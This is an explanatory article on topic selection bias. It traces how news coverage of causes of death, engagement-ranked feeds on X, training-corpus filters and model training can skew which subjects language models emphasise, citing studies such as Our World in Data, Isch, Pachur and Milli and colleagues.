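# Topic selection bias in news feeds and training data, and its effect on language models

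## How a topic gets from the world into a model's output

Topic selection bias is a systematic gap between how much attention subjects receive and some stated standard, such as how often they occur or how many people they affect. Since the mid-twentieth century, journalism scholars have studied how editors select news. The question now also concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them on web text, a good deal of which consists of news stories and people's reactions to them. If that text overrepresents violence and scandal, the models' output may too, though each step from world events to model output needs testing.

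If a murder and a fatal heart attack happen in the same American city on the same day, the local newspaper runs stories on the murder suspect, the motive and eventually the trial. The heart attack gets a family notice at most. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, according to Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), so a newspaper that treated these deaths as news would have to repeat the same headline daily.

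Readers then share the murder story on a social platform that uses engagement-based ranking. An algorithm predicts how likely each user is to engage with a post by liking it, replying to it, sharing it or lingering on it, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top of the user's feed. A story that makes people angry enough to reply can move up the feed.

Months later, a developer assembles a corpus, the text a model will learn from. Programs that download web pages collect the newspaper's reports and the blog posts that discuss them, whether or not popularity on the feed played a part. The corpus contains almost nothing about the man who had the heart attack, although it covers heart disease through other sources, such as medical sites and encyclopedias. Finally, somebody asks the finished model to name the main dangers of living in that city, write a short story set there,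 or pick five items for a morning digest.

A topic passes through five stages: event, news coverage, ranked feed, training corpus, and model output. At each transition, a person or a program decides what to pass on.

### Bias compared with what?

Selection concerns which subjects get attention, and framing concerns how a story presents its subject. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) makes the same distinction between what to cover and how to cover it. A newspaper selects a murder by putting it on page one, and frames it by presenting the killing as a failure of policing rather than a family quarrel. Selection and framing often occur together. According to *News as selection bias*, journalists are more likely to report opinion polls that show bigger changes, and then more likely to present them as stories of change, even when the change is within the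 margin of error.

Topic selection bias is different from falsehood. Every murder report in a newspaper may be accurate while the newspaper as a whole gives a badly skewed idea of how people die. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on media bias, accordingly excludes fake news and classifies selection as a reporting bias, separate from biases in wording.

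Partisan slant is harder to separate from topic selection bias, because an outlet can favor a party through its choice of what to report. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how the political scientist Tim Groeling compared the presidential approval polls that four American television networks commissioned with the ones they aired on the evening news. CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise. Fox News's *Special Report* was 67% less likely to report a rise in his approval than a fall. This selection is partisan because it favors one party, whereas a newspaper can over-cover murder without favoring anybody.

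Researchers studying selection bias can usually see which stories editors ran but not which ones they passed over. Groeling's design also avoided this problem, by using the networks' own polls as the list of stories they could have run. Without such a list, or a count of events from outside the media, researchers can't support a claim of selection bias.

The representation ratio is a topic's share of coverage divided by its share of the standard. A ratio of 1 means coverage is proportionate, 5 means the topic gets five times as much coverage as it would if coverage were proportionate, and 0.2 means it gets a fifth as much. Our World in Data calculated these ratios for the *New York Times*, using deaths as the standard, and got 43 for homicide.

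Another reasonable standard is years of life lost, based on life expectancy at the age of death. In figures from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), homicide caused 950 of the state's 112,906 deaths in 2022, or 0.8%. It accounted for 40,980 of the 1,803,162 years of life lost, or 2.3%, because murder victims tend to die young. Each homicide accounted for about 43 lost years on average, compared with about 13 for each death from heart disease in the department's 2023 figures.

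Suppose, using an invented number, that a North Carolina newspaper gives homicide 2% of its coverage of death. Homicide's representation ratio is then 2.4 by deaths and 0.9 by years lost, so the newspaper overcovers it by the first measure and slightly undercovers it by the second. Years lost can also be calculated in different ways. America's Health Rankings counts only the years before age 75, so a death at five counts as 70 years lost, a death at 70 as five, and a death at 80 as zero.

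Public importance can't be counted. A murder by a police officer, or the third murder in a series, may deserve far more coverage than one death would otherwise get, because readers can respond by voting or taking precautions. Nieman Lab (2019), writing about an earlier comparison of deaths and coverage, asked whether the media should reflect what people die from at all. Our World in Data doesn't call for an exact match, and concedes that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business. A ratio of 43 therefore shows that coverage doesn't match the death statistics, but calling that mismatch a fault requires a further argument.

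### Why the murder gets through

Three ideas from the study of journalism describe the early part of the chain, and gatekeeping is the oldest. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin used "gatekeeper" for whoever decides what passes through a channel. In *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, White (1964) applied the word to an editor at a Midwestern morning newspaper. For one week in February 1949, this "Mr. Gates" kept every news agency dispatch he rejected and wrote the reason on it. He used about a tenth of what he received. Many of his reasons concerned space, but others were matters of taste or politics ("He's too Red").

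Crime made up 4.4% of the agency copy that reached Mr. Gates and 3.2% of what he printed, a printed-to-received ratio of about 0.7. Science went from 1.7% to 4.9%, a ratio of nearly 3. One editor's choices in one week are weak evidence about newspapers in general, and the agencies had already selected stories before he saw them. But his choices do show that a gatekeeper can reduce a lurid topic's share of the news as well as increase it.

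News values are the properties that make an event likely to become news. Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, proposed twelve, and a murder has many of them. It is negative, rare, easy to interpret, and committed by a particular person. It also suits a daily newspaper because it begins and ends between one issue and the next, whereas heart disease develops over decades, with no obvious day on which to report it. Galtung and Ruge hypothesized that people at every step from reporter to reader select news by much the same principles and then exaggerate whatever made it newsworthy, so news that passes through more steps becomes more distorted.

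Support for this particular claim is weak, though the theory is attractive. Galtung and Ruge reasoned mostly from common-sense psychology and acknowledged that they had no baseline of what really happened to test the cumulative effect against. *International News*, a later article in the same journal, judged most tests of the theory far from satisfactory, partly because they left out data from outside the media.

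Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues the public thinks are important. During the 1968 presidential election, the issues that voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, named as most important were roughly those the news had covered most over the previous month. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that most later comparisons between the news ranking of issues and the public's found correlations of 0.5 or more. A correlation alone can't show whether the news influences the public's priorities or the public's priorities influence the news, but researchers have also studied agenda-setting in laboratory experiments. The effect has limits. Saturation coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal did not persuade most Americans that it mattered for judging the president's performance.

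### Multiplying the stages

A simple model ties the chain together. Start with a topic's share of the world by whatever standard applies, multiply by one factor for each step, and rescale so that all the topics add up to 100%:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i \, n_i \, r_i \, c_i \, m_i}{\sum_j p_j \, n_j \, r_j \, c_j \, m_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s real-world share and $w_i$ is its share of the model's output. The factors stand for news coverage ($n$), feed ranking ($r$), the making of the corpus ($c$) and the model itself ($m$). A topic with a factor of 2 at some step gets through that step twice as readily as a topic with a factor of 1. Doubling every topic's factor at a step does not change the output shares, because only the factors' relative sizes matter. The final representation ratio is $w_i / p_i$.

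All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Topic | Share of the world | News | Feed | Corpus | Model | Product of factors | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 1% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 13.4% |
| Heart disease | 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 8.0% |
| Everything else | 79% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 78.6% |

Murder ends up with a representation ratio above 13, even though none of its factors exceeds 3. Heart disease starts with twenty times murder's share but ends with a much smaller share than murder.

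A later step can also undo an earlier one. Suppose the corpus builders filter out most violent material, which lowers murder's corpus factor from 1.5 to one ninth. The four factors then multiply to exactly 1, and murder's share of the output drops to 1.1%, close to its real share. Heart disease recovers only to 9.1%, less than half of its real share, because removing articles about murder doesn't add the missing articles about heart disease. I expect this asymmetry to matter for real filters too.

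The formula leaves out a lot and is mainly useful for keeping track of which step a study measured. A corpus also includes text that never passed through a newsroom or a feed, such as textbooks and manuals, so topics actually reach a model through several parallel chains. The factors can also depend on one another. For example, a feed might promote murder stories only because of how newspapers headline them. Finally, $m$ varies with the request. A user who asks about chest pain will hear about heart disease whatever the mix of topics in the corpus.

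### What training does to a topic

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage gives them a different kind of control over the topics in its output. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and what tends to follow what. A topic that fills more of the training text accounts for more of those adjustments.

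Continual pretraining applies the pretraining procedure to an existing model, using new raw text such as a year of social media posts. Researchers can use it to change the mix of topics and observe the result without paying to train a model from scratch.

Post-training shapes how a pretrained model answers. Trainers show it examples of good responses and reward the responses that people, or other models, rate highly. In the formula, post-training changes $m$ but not $c$. A post-trained model may seldom mention murder even if its corpus was full of murders, or may favor dramatic stories despite a balanced corpus if raters preferred them. Readers therefore cannot tell from a skew in a finished chatbot's answers which stage produced it.

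### What a filter looks at

Before pretraining, developers usually discard part of the text they gathered. A quality filter keeps pages that a rule or a trained classifier rates as well written or informative. A toxicity filter removes text for abusive or obscene wording. A topic-level ethics filter removes or down-weights documents because their subject is unethical or harmful, whatever their wording. The table illustrates the differences by showing how each filter, if it worked exactly as defined, would treat a sober report of a massacre, an insulting post about football, and a politely worded recruitment leaflet for a violent group.

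| Text | Quality filter | Toxicity filter | Topic-level ethics filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober report of a massacre | Keeps | Keeps | Removes or down-weights |
| Insulting post about football | Probably removes | Removes | Keeps |
| Polite recruitment leaflet | Keeps if well written | Keeps | Removes or down-weights |

The leaflet is arguably the most dangerous of the three, yet it passes the filters for both writing quality and politeness. Filtering by subject would remove the massacre report, even though a reader might well want a model to be able to report that the massacre happened.

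Being sensational is also different from being unethical. The rescue of a child from a well is sensational even if nobody in the story did anything wrong. A dry memo on how to hide a factory's toxic waste from inspectors is unethical but would bore most readers. A filter designed to remove harmful subjects would keep the rescue, along with celebrity weddings and shark sightings, so it could work as intended and still leave the corpus tilted toward the dramatic.

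A report about wrongdoing does not endorse it. A violent group may recruit people with a leaflet, and a newspaper investigating the group may quote the same sentences to warn people against joining. A filter that removes text based only on its subject would discard both the leaflet and the investigation.

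## Causes of death in American news

Deaths are a good starting point for measuring skewed coverage because American authorities record a main cause for each one, and no such register exists for scandals or acts of kindness. Counting the coverage is harder, because a researcher has to decide whether an article is about heart disease or only mentions it.

Our World in Data calculated its ratio of 43 for homicide by comparing American deaths in 2023 with that year's online articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. The researchers took the 12 leading causes of death and added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism because the media cover them heavily. The 15 causes accounted for about 2.35 million deaths, or 76% of the national total, including 16 deaths from terrorism.

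Our World in Data counted articles by searching Media Cloud, an open database of online news. An article counted toward heart disease if it contained a phrase such as "heart attack" or "high blood pressure" and also had related words within 1,000 words of each other. The researchers added the second condition to exclude passing mentions. They also adjusted the searches by hand, for example by leaving articles that mentioned golf out of the count for stroke. An article didn't have to report a death, so a story about insulin prices counted toward diabetes.

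Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but got 7% of the coverage in articles about the 15 causes, a joint representation ratio of about 0.13 (7/56). Homicide and terrorism together got more than half of that coverage. Not all sudden deaths get so much extra attention. Accidents caused 7.8% of the deaths and got 9.7% of the New York Times's coverage, a ratio of 1.2.

The three outlets differed little, although the researchers had picked them partly for their different politics. Fox News wrote somewhat more about homicide and the New York Times somewhat more about terrorism. Partisan selection therefore can't explain much of this skew. Shared news values are a likelier cause, as is readers' tendency to click on stories about murder more than on stories about kidney disease.

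The overall picture also changed little with the method. Requiring repeated mentions often cut the number of articles by half or more, and it cut coverage of some diseases further, mostly because obituaries name a cause of death without discussing it. But counting single mentions gave broadly similar results. A collection of more than 200 American news sources did too, though it had more about cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less about terrorism. Coverage didn't match global deaths either, since malaria and tuberculosis got almost none.

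Individual ratios are less stable. Our World in Data's 2019 version of the comparison used the New York Times and the Guardian. Cancer received 13–14% of coverage in that version, according to *Perceptions of control over different causes of death and the accuracy of risk estimations*. In 2023, it received about 4% of coverage in the New York Times. Heart disease received 2–3% in both versions.

The searches for violent deaths were also very broad. The homicide terms include "assault", "shooting" and "execution", so they pick up attacks in which nobody died and killings in other countries. The terrorism count includes attacks abroad, such as Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, but the death count covers only the United States. The ratio for terrorism, which is over 18,000 and implies that terrorism got about 12% of the New York Times's coverage, is therefore too high as a measure of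 how newspapers treat American deaths. If nine-tenths of the terrorism articles were about foreign attacks, removing them would still leave a ratio of about 2,000. Removing half of the homicide articles would leave homicide's ratio above 20.

### Articles per death

Isch's 2025 study, *Death in the news*, compared monthly deaths from 14 risks with coverage by major American publishers from 1999 to 2020. The collection contained 823,406 articles, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism.

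These numbers aren't directly comparable with representation ratios, because collecting more articles of the same kind lowers the number of deaths per article but doesn't change a representation ratio. If Isch had added enough similar newspapers to double the number of articles, the figure for heart disease would have fallen to about 160. Dividing the heart disease figure by each cause's figure removes this effect, because the total number of articles cancels out. The result is the number of articles per death for that cause, as a multiple of the number for heart disease.

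| Cause | Our World in Data (New York Times, 2023) | Isch (1999–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 | 1 |
| Homicide | about 450 | about 110 |
| Terrorism | about 190,000 | about 12,000 |

Both columns show very large gaps, but the columns differ from each other by a factor of 4 for homicide and 16 for terrorism. Differences in search terms, outlets and years could all contribute. The years probably matter a lot for terrorism, because Isch's period includes the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people and so lowered the number of articles per death.

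Isch also used the long period to test whether a cause gets more coverage when it kills more people. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease and deaths from it followed similar trends, while coverage of cancer had no visible connection with cancer deaths. Across all the risks, changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

### The case for uneven coverage

An editor could argue that death counts are the wrong standard for news coverage, because a murder can matter to the public in ways that a heart attack usually doesn't.

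*Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman 2019) offers some support for this reply. In a survey, 3,000 Americans compared pairs of risks from a list of 100, judging, for example, which risk killed more people, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the federal government should spend more money to reduce. Their spending priorities followed their judgments about unfairness and government responsibility much more closely than their beliefs about harm. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths but third for spending. People who know that terrorism kills few Americans may reasonably still want to read a lot about it.

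The same survey makes the neglect of disease harder to defend, though. In Friedman's full rankings, cancer and heart disease were the respondents' top two spending priorities, and homicide came 15th. Spending priorities aren't the same as news priorities, and past coverage may have shaped people's sense of what is unfair, but a newspaper that followed these rankings would probably give cancer and heart disease more than the 7% they get between them.

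Novelty and preventability don't fully explain the gap either. If editors were mainly reporting change, coverage would track deaths over time better than it does in Isch's data. Death rates from heart disease and cancer have also fallen dramatically since the 1990s, which is a change worth reporting. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) sorted deaths by underlying causes such as smoking and diet. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017 but got the least attention in Media Cloud of all the causes studied. Poor diet got the most, so newspapers don't ignore all preventable illness, but preventability clearly doesn't determine coverage.

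Counting years of life lost would help the editor somewhat, since it would lower a ratio of 43 to about 16, based on the North Carolina figures.

Suppose homicide and terrorism deserved all the space they got, about 55% of the coverage. If newspapers had divided the remaining 45% among the other 13 causes in proportion to deaths, heart disease and cancer would have received roughly a quarter of the total coverage, but they got 7%. Arguments about crime can't explain that gap, because the gap comes from how newspapers divide their coverage among diseases, accidents, suicides and overdoses.

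### What readers believe

The classic evidence that skewed newspapers can skew their readers' beliefs comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon, mostly students, about 41 causes of death. In one experiment, participants chose which of two causes killed more Americans. Only 20% of the students picked stroke over accidents, although stroke killed 85% more people. In another, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause after seeing the correct figure for one of them. They thought accidents killed about as many people as all diseases combined, when diseases killed 15 times as many.

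Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, regardless of how dramatic the causes were. They also tended to give higher estimates than this pattern predicted for sensational causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and lower estimates for undramatic causes, such as diabetes and asthma. These deviations from the pattern had a correlation of almost 0.6 with the number of deaths from each cause that a local newspaper reported. Warning a new group of participants about media publicity didn't make their answers more accurate.

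The participants underestimated deaths from homicide, but by less than the general pattern predicted. Their typical estimates were about 8,400 or 3,700 deaths a year, depending on which correct figure they had seen, and the true number was nearly 19,000. People often retell this result incorrectly, as a finding that the public thinks murder is more common than it is.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested whether the finding holds up. Pachur searched 816 articles and found only two later studies, one from Germany and one from Switzerland, that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates for these causes. Pachur ranked the causes by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates, then checked whether dramatic causes ranked higher in coverage and estimates than in actual deaths.

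Dramatic causes of death ranked too high in the media in all three datasets, but in people's estimates only in the 1978 dataset. In the paper, subtitled "Biased media, but unbiased minds", Pachur reports the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Pooling the datasets gave a factor of about 2,400 in favor of a media skew toward dramatic causes, and a factor of about 7 against a matching skew in people's estimates.

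In every dataset, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall among their acquaintances predicted their estimates. Pachur suggests that people discount what they remember from the media and rely on what has happened to people they know. Language models have no acquaintances, so a later section covers their frequency estimates separately.

The phrase "unbiased minds" overstates the evidence, however. The German and Swiss studies had only 45 and 85 participants. Because the analysis used ranks, it also could not detect a tenfold overestimate of homicide deaths that left the order of the causes unchanged. When Pachur added eight datasets that had measured only people's estimates, the pooled result still leaned against an effect of drama but was inconclusive. The Technical University of Munich (2024) exaggerated when it described these extra studies as confirming the conclusion.

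Friedman's much larger American survey supports a weaker version of Pachur's claim. People seem to know roughly what kills Americans, but they make some large mistakes about particular causes. Respondents' ranking of the 100 risks by deaths had a correlation of 0.82 with actual deaths. They answered 72% of the comparisons correctly, and did equally well on the tenth of risks with the most newspaper mentions. But they also made the kind of errors that skewed coverage would produce. They ranked homicide 9th when it was 28th, terrorism 51st when it was 73rd, and air pollution 63rd when it was 6th.

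The news may have more influence on how worried people are. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely got any. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous neighborhoods have reason both to worry and to follow it. People also often misjudge trends. Crime has fallen a lot since 1993, but in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys over that period, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before. Knowing how their acquaintances died probably doesn't help people much in judging whether crime is rising.

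News coverage of deaths was already heavily skewed before ranked feeds existed. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in the *Eugene Register-Guard*, an Oregon daily, on 184 days in 1975. They found 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide killed more Americans, and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Feeds may have increased the skew since then, because newsrooms now compete for clicks, and this could explain part of the skew in the 2023 figures.

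## What X's engagement ranking shows people

Whether ranked feeds add to the skew in the news depends on which posts they move up. Much of the best evidence comes from X, called Twitter until July 2023. Its users can choose between a "For you" feed, which an algorithm ranks by predicted engagement, and a chronological "Following" feed, so researchers can collect and compare both feeds for the same person at the same time.

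### How a post gets its score

When a user opens the ranked feed, the algorithm starts with a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, it estimates the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

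$$s = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $s$ is the post's score, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives that reaction. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a feed ranks two posts using only likes (weight 1) and replies (weight 27). The percentages in this table are invented.

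| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Readers who say they want such posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer on new bus routes | 10% | 0.5% | 0.235 | 70% |
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 3% | 3% | 0.84 | 30% |

The insult scores 3.6 times as high as the explainer, although it is less likely to get a like and most readers don't want to see it. If likes and replies had equal weights, the explainer would score higher, at 0.105 to the insult's 0.06. The insult scores higher when a reply counts for more than 2.8 likes.

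The formula has no term for a post's subject or for why somebody replied to it. An angry reply therefore adds as much to the score as a friendly one, and posts about murder rank higher than posts about heart attacks only if people are more likely to react to the posts about murder.

A platform could instead ask people which posts they want to see and rank by their answers. Many platforms already use some survey answers and "Show less" clicks in their rankings. But users answer surveys far less often than they like or reply to posts, so rankings still depend mostly on engagement. Platforms funded by advertising also have a financial reason to rank by engagement, because doing so keeps people on the site. In Twitter's own randomized tests, users spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

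### A change of tone more than of topic

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feeds. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from each user's chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they judged what the author was feeling, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was about a political or social issue, they also rated its political leaning and its hostility toward the other side. Many people took part more than once, so the data covered 1,730 pairs of feeds.

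Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. In their supplement, Milli and colleagues report that the tweet's writer came across as at least slightly angry in 26% of ranked tweets and 18% of chronological ones. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much as anger, and happiness barely changed.

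Partisanship and hostility toward the author's political out-group (Republicans for a Democratic author, and vice versa) each rose by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants also felt somewhat worse about their own out-group after reading the ranked tweets. Using the language model GPT-4 to answer the same questions about the tweets' content gave broadly similar results, so the findings probably don't depend on how sensitive the participants were to hostile language.

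The study provides much less information about topic. The only question about each tweet's subject was whether it concerned a political or social issue, and the number of political tweets differed little between the two feeds. At the end, participants also chose up to two broad categories, such as entertainment, politics or news, to describe the tweets as a whole. But they had seen both feeds' tweets mixed together, so these answers can't show how the feeds differed, and no category was as specific as crime or illness. The data therefore can't show whether ranking favors tweets about murder over tweets about heart disease.

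Even the two figures of 0.24 could reflect topic as well as tone. Milli and colleagues scored every nonpolitical tweet as zero for partisanship and hostility, so a feed with more political tweets would score higher even if those tweets were no more hostile or partisan. But tone did differ among political tweets alone. In the ranked feed, 44% of them were hostile to the out-group and 62% expressed anger, compared with 37% and 52% in the chronological feed. Dividing the hostility rate for all tweets by the rate for political tweets suggests that the ranked feed was also slightly more political, at about 26% of tweets compared with 23%. This is a rough estimate because the two rates may weight users differently.

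Engagement ranking did a reasonable job for sports, jokes and hobbies, but a worse job for politics. Overall, participants wanted to see 65% of the tweets in the ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed, and they rejected 13% of the tweets in each. Among political tweets, they rejected 22% in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed.

### Ranking by what people say they want

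Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent, and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this stated-preference feed were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed.

The improvement had a drawback, because people mostly rejected tweets from the other side. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer of those tweets. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A Democrat using this feed would see fewer Republicans insulting Democrats but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. The feed also did no better than the engagement-ranked one at improving how participants felt about the other side.

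Engagement ranking can expose some users to more opposing views. Right-leaning tweets made up 16% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' ranked feeds, twice their share in the chronological feeds. For right-leaning users, left-leaning tweets made up 21% of political tweets in both feeds. The ranked feeds also contained more hostility than the chronological ones.

This trade-off may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of tweets without out-group hostility, they got a much less hostile feed without the increase in agreeable views. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them preselected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find polite tweets from the other side that users would welcome.

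Asking about one tweet at a time may also make people look more closed-minded than they are. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about their feeds as a whole, including the balance of perspectives. Someone might say they don't want each of five tweets by political opponents when asked about them one by one, and still want a few of those tweets in their feed.

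Stated preferences can also conflict with enjoyment. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually want with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to accept the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service. A ranking algorithm that counts only clicks would reflect people's enjoyment but not their sense that the time was less well spent.

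### News outlets lose ground

The two Twitter feeds showed very different mixes of accounts. Reuters had 532 tweets in the participants' chronological feeds and 14 in their ranked feeds, and the *New York Times* fell from 529 to 135. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the year before, rose from 151 to 1,387, or about 8% of tweets in the ranked feeds. The technology newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Other accounts that appeared more often in the ranked feeds included President Biden's official account, political commentators, HumansNoContext, and FightHaven.

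These comparisons use the chronological feed as a baseline, and that feed favors accounts that post often. An account that posts fifty times a day takes up far more of it than one that posts once, and news agencies post constantly. Reuters's fall shows that ranking removes this advantage, but not necessarily that the algorithm penalizes news.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected a much larger sample in the summer of 2023. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts from each ranked and chronological feed, about 268,000 posts of each type, and software then classified the posts and accounts. In the table below, the ratio is a category's share of the ranked feed divided by its share of the chronological feed, so it works like a representation ratio with the chronological feed as the standard.

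| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |

The amount of politics changed little, which fits the earlier study. The ratio of 1.08 is far smaller than the ratio of 43 that Our World in Data found for homicide in the *New York Times*. The mix of accounts changed much more. A user who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed would see less than half as much from news organizations and about a quarter more from activists.

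"Political content" is a broad category, though, so its share could stay the same even if posts about violent crime replaced posts about the budget. The ratios for kinds of account don't show whether this happened either, because an activist and a newspaper can both post about the same murder. The feed's contribution to topic selection bias on particular subjects remains unmeasured.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

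Gauthier and colleagues also tested how the feeds affected people. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

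Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also made them 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It did not detectably change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one.

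The shift in priorities looks like agenda-setting, and people's existing priorities can't explain it, because chance decided who got the ranked feed. But attention may not be the only cause. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts as well as slightly more politics, so the posts may have persuaded people by argument. The headline figure also pools several issues, so we can't tell from it whether concern about crime specifically rose.

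Among the 3,759 people who started with the ranked feed, switching it off changed none of these attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm affects whom people follow. Participants who switched it on began following more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Long-time users of the ranked feed already follow many of the accounts it showed them, so they keep seeing those accounts after they switch it off.

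This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People who had opted out of the default feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but these people may also have differed in personality traits that nobody measured. The effects also appear to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Because the most important group had only about 1,200 people, the individual results are less certain than the overall finding that attitudes moved in a conservative direction.

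The result helps explain earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which academic researchers ran in cooperation with the platforms' owner, Meta, during the 2020 American election. Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw a different amount of political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization over three months.

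The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and switching off X's algorithm had no effect either. Many people took the Meta result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence, but if earlier use of the ranked feed has lasting effects, Facebook's algorithm could have influenced people before the experiment began. The result doesn't show that it did. X and Facebook have different users and owners, and only an experiment that switched Facebook's algorithm on for new users could test whether X's result carries over.

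Other experiments give the explanation some support. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized, though leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow, which switching to a chronological feed doesn't do. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers moved posts with partisan hostility up or down in users' X feeds, which changed how users felt about the opposing party. Tone can therefore affect those feelings even when X's own algorithm has no measurable effect on polarization.

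### Replying to what you dislike

Epstein and colleagues studied whether X's ranked feed in September and October 2024 promoted posts that matched users' values. Their 715 American participants reported how important they found each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labeled the values that posts expressed. The researchers considered only posts from accounts the participants followed and measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

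The posts available from followed accounts matched participants' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm tended to promote posts expressing values that mattered less to participants (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, Republicans' correlation was very slightly positive, while Democrats' was still about −0.20.

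These correlations are modest. A related study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), let people choose which values their X feed should promote, then re-ranked the feed by those values. The new order had almost no correlation with X's order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.06. Ranking by engagement therefore seems mostly unrelated to people's values, rather than systematically opposed to them.

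The 2024 data are also slightly more informative about subject matter than the earlier studies. The algorithm promoted posts expressing rule-following, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts expressing care for others or concern for nature. Posts about crime and border control probably often express a concern for security, but a post praising the fire department might too, so the result is at most a hint that the feed favors frightening topics.

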